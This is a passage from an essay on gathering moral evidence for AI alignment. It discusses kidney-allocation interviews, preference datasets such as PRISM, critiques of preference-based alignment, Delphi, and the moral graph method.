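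Participants chose A for different reasons. One thought that the patients' advantages cancelled out and chose the one who had waited longer. Another imagined that the dependent was a child and that, with 10 more years, the patient would leave behind a young adult instead, but added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A reward model would treat these choices as identical, whereas a critic would distinguish them. If the dependent were an elderly parent, as in the earlier experiments, only the second participant would lose their reason for choosing A.

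Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether some fact was relevant. For instance, one had said the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients came to see those hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six said they were unsure of some of their judgements, and some of these six said more information about the patients might change their answers.

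The interviews also cast doubt on a common way of modelling moral choices, which gives a patient a fixed number of points for each year of life, each dependent and so on, and adds them up. Boerstler and colleagues used such a model in part of their analysis. But 10 of the 20 people Keswani interviewed used cut-offs or other rules that don't fit such a model. One refused to count two dependents as more than one, because losing a parent is terrible however many children it happens to. Others counted dependents only if they were young. A more flexible model could learn to predict such choices, but Keswani and colleagues argue that people would have little reason to trust it if it reached the same choices by a different process.

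Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and people may invent reasons for choices they have already made. Keswani and colleagues recruited members of the public whether or not they had experience of kidney disease. The participants could say how a case struck them, but few could have reported what it is like to spend five years on a waiting list. A hospital that wanted moral evidence about kidney allocation would need such reports too.

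### Keeping more of the person in the data

Interviews are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each person on a larger scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models, some on subjects that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models replied to the first message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to the participant's profile.

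This solves some of the problems with bare comparisons. Participants could use a slider to rate both answers as terrible. A critic can check whether a 60/40 split follows age, religion or country, and can object that the sample leaves someone out. After each conversation, participants wrote an average of 29 words on what was good or bad about it. That is enough room to complain that an answer was preachy, but hardly enough to describe an experience that changed their mind.

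In the survey, participants rated how important it was for an AI model to have various qualities, such as being factual or creative. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be responsible. A developer who relied only on general statements would reach different conclusions from one who relied only on reactions to particular replies. Misak would want both, since a principle and a reaction to a case can each correct the other. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI's values should matter much. Their ratings of the importance of value alignment averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely.

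Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in late 2023, in English only, and acknowledge that their sample skews white, Western and educated. Later datasets have tried to improve on this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, which covers five countries and languages and was then the largest open preference dataset. Several people judge the same prompt, and the dataset includes explanations of their choices in their own words. *PLURAL* (2026) adds another dataset from several countries, with about 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil. It criticises PRISM for being too Western and for lacking diverse values, though its source for the second criticism is the team behind Community Alignment, a rival dataset.

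The written explanations are probably the most useful addition, because a critic can dispute them. If many people preferred the defence of hanging because they believed hanging deters murder, evidence about deterrence would bear on their choice. But a reward model that learns only from the choices does not use the explanations.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that better data would not be enough, because satisfying preferences is the wrong aim. They criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which holds that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences and that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this view, an AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or some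 combination of everyone's preferences if it serves many people.

One of their objections is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, as the participant who imagined a child did when choosing patient A. A second is that people cannot always place their values on a single scale. Someone may care about both saving the most years of life and being fair to whoever has waited longest, without a fixed rate of exchange between the two. A model that gives each patient one score assumes such a rate. Third, expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A contented Robben Island warder could use it to work out how to get what he wanted, but it would give him no reason to want anything else.

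Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even favouring simple explanations of behaviour cannot rule out absurd ones. If a man always chooses tea over coffee, he may prefer tea, but his choices fit equally well with the hypothesis that he prefers coffee and always fails to choose what he prefers. To exclude that hypothesis, researchers have to assume something about how people make mistakes, and they can't derive this assumption from his choices alone.

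Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. A system that allocated kidneys would then follow rules that patients, doctors and the public could accept, regardless of which patients people tend to pick in surveys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and do not claim to have settled the matter.

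The objections are convincing against treating preferences as the goal, but much weaker against treating them as evidence. The proposed alternative, a negotiated standard, needs such evidence, since people can't negotiate a standard for chatbots without finding out how the chatbots' answers strike those who will live with them. But the South African government and its warders could have negotiated a standard for a good warder without asking a prisoner. The result of a negotiation depends on who counts as having a stake, which is a moral question that the negotiators can't settle by agreeing among themselves.

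The best case for preference data is that they are easy to collect and cover a wide range of questions. In a single month, Kirk and colleagues obtained 68,371 ratings, covering questions that philosophers and engineers might not have thought to ask. Some of the ratings may record reactions that people can't yet explain, which a method that accepted only well-stated reasons would miss. Carmita Wood would have had trouble saying what was wrong with an answer that told her to take the professor's behaviour as a compliment, but she could easily have rated it as terrible.

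Preference data could therefore give a developer reason to reconsider an instruction, as a recalcitrant experience gives a believer reason to reconsider a belief. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot never to take sides on a moral question, and people in many countries dislike its neutral answer about slavery. Their ratings do not prove the instruction wrong, but they give the company reason to reexamine it and to ask some of these people what they object to. To do this, the company needs to know who gave each rating, and it needs raters whose backgrounds differ enough that they won't all make the same mistake. It also has to investigate surprising results, because simply training the chatbot to get higher ratings will raise the ratings without showing anyone what was wrong with the instruction.

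### Delphi and the prediction of moral verdicts

Some researchers have tried to train AI directly on moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a system that gives short verdicts on everyday situations described to it. Its makers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples drawn from existing datasets. Crowdworkers supplied the judgements in those datasets, and the Norm Bank contains them unchanged.

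*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of these judgements are not moral. Delphi replied "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which reports a religious rule. The paper also doubts that anyone could describe a representative sample of morally relevant situations, let alone show that the Norm Bank is one.

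The first objection matters because different kinds of judgement depend on different evidence. An allergy test could overturn the verdict on soy milk, but no such test could overturn a verdict on hanging, and a critic can't learn from a one-line reply what would. She can point out that Delphi's verdict on one case is inconsistent with its verdict on another, or that most people would disagree with it, but she can't attack its grounds, because the training data mostly record what crowdworkers thought and not why. Delphi's makers rightly call its judgements "descriptive". But a system can describe a community's judgements perfectly and still be wrong about right and wrong. For example, a system that had learned to predict the white jurors in Lee's novel would have wrongly convicted Tom Robinson.

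Researchers have since tried to record considerations as well as verdicts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists ValuePrism, which links 31,000 human-written situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties that might bear on them. This is a clear advance on Delphi, because a critic of a verdict based on ValuePrism could argue that a listed duty does not apply or that a right is missing. However, a machine generated the considerations and people only checked them, so the list is likely to contain what people already say about a situation and to omit what only someone who had been in it would notice.

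### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues come closest to asking for the experience behind a judgement. An OpenAI programme supported their study of 500 people, who were chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

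A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what lay behind it. It could ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about a person they admired for living by it. It used the conversation to write a "values card", a short list of what someone who holds the value pays attention to when making a choice. For the girl's question, a card might list people in her life who have more experience, or ways of helping her decide without pushing her in either direction. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

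Klingefjord and colleagues then compared the cards. They count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. A move became a link in the "moral graph" if most people who judged it agreed that the person had become wiser. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

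Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a context. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other values that rank highly. If one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, both judgements count in favour of D. A value that few people thought of can therefore rank first, but a single bad judgement can also promote every value above it in the chain.

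After the process, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. This sense of fairness is important if a company is going to use the result, but it does not show that the values at the top are the wisest.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for evidence that experience counted. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of them (22 per cent). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one question. The rise also counts as a success only if these women are better judges of how to advise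 the girl, and Misak would give them special authority only about what it was like to face the decision.

A critic can do more with a moral graph than with a reward score. She can find the link that ranks one value above another, see the context it applies to, and trace the higher-ranked value back to what participants told the interviewer. She might argue that the link fails in a different context because a value that suits an adult would leave a frightened 14-year-old without help. If she is right, the developers can remove that link and keep the rest.

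But the method also removes some of what a critic would want to discuss. Someone who says that abortion is murder is making a claim about abortion, which might be true or false. The interview turns this claim into a value about how to advise a girl, which people with opposite views on abortion may well share. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they think that many apparent conflicts of value are clashes of slogans. They are probably right about advice, but the disagreement about abortion remains, and the graph contains nothing that could count for or against either side.

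The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could influence the result. Researchers could measure this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story about someone who moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also said the person had become wiser, the link would reflect the story's persuasiveness rather than a judgement about the two values.

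Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet shown that people would prefer a chatbot trained on a moral graph, and their participants were all American. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include the makers of the moral graph and leading critics of the preferentist approach, have since extended the project in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They aim to align institutions as well as AI, using what they call "thick models of value".

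In 2024 the moral graph's developers suggested improving it by replacing GPT-4's stories with participants' own accounts of how their values changed, which would bring it much closer to what Misak recommends. A woman who had once wanted to be told what to do about her pregnancy, and later came to think she had needed something else, could describe what changed her mind. Other participants would then be judging an evaluative report from someone who had been through the experience, and could ask whether she was typical, whether she remembered it accurately and whether her conclusion followed. To make that possible, the developers would have to keep her story attached to the value it supports and give her a way to reply.
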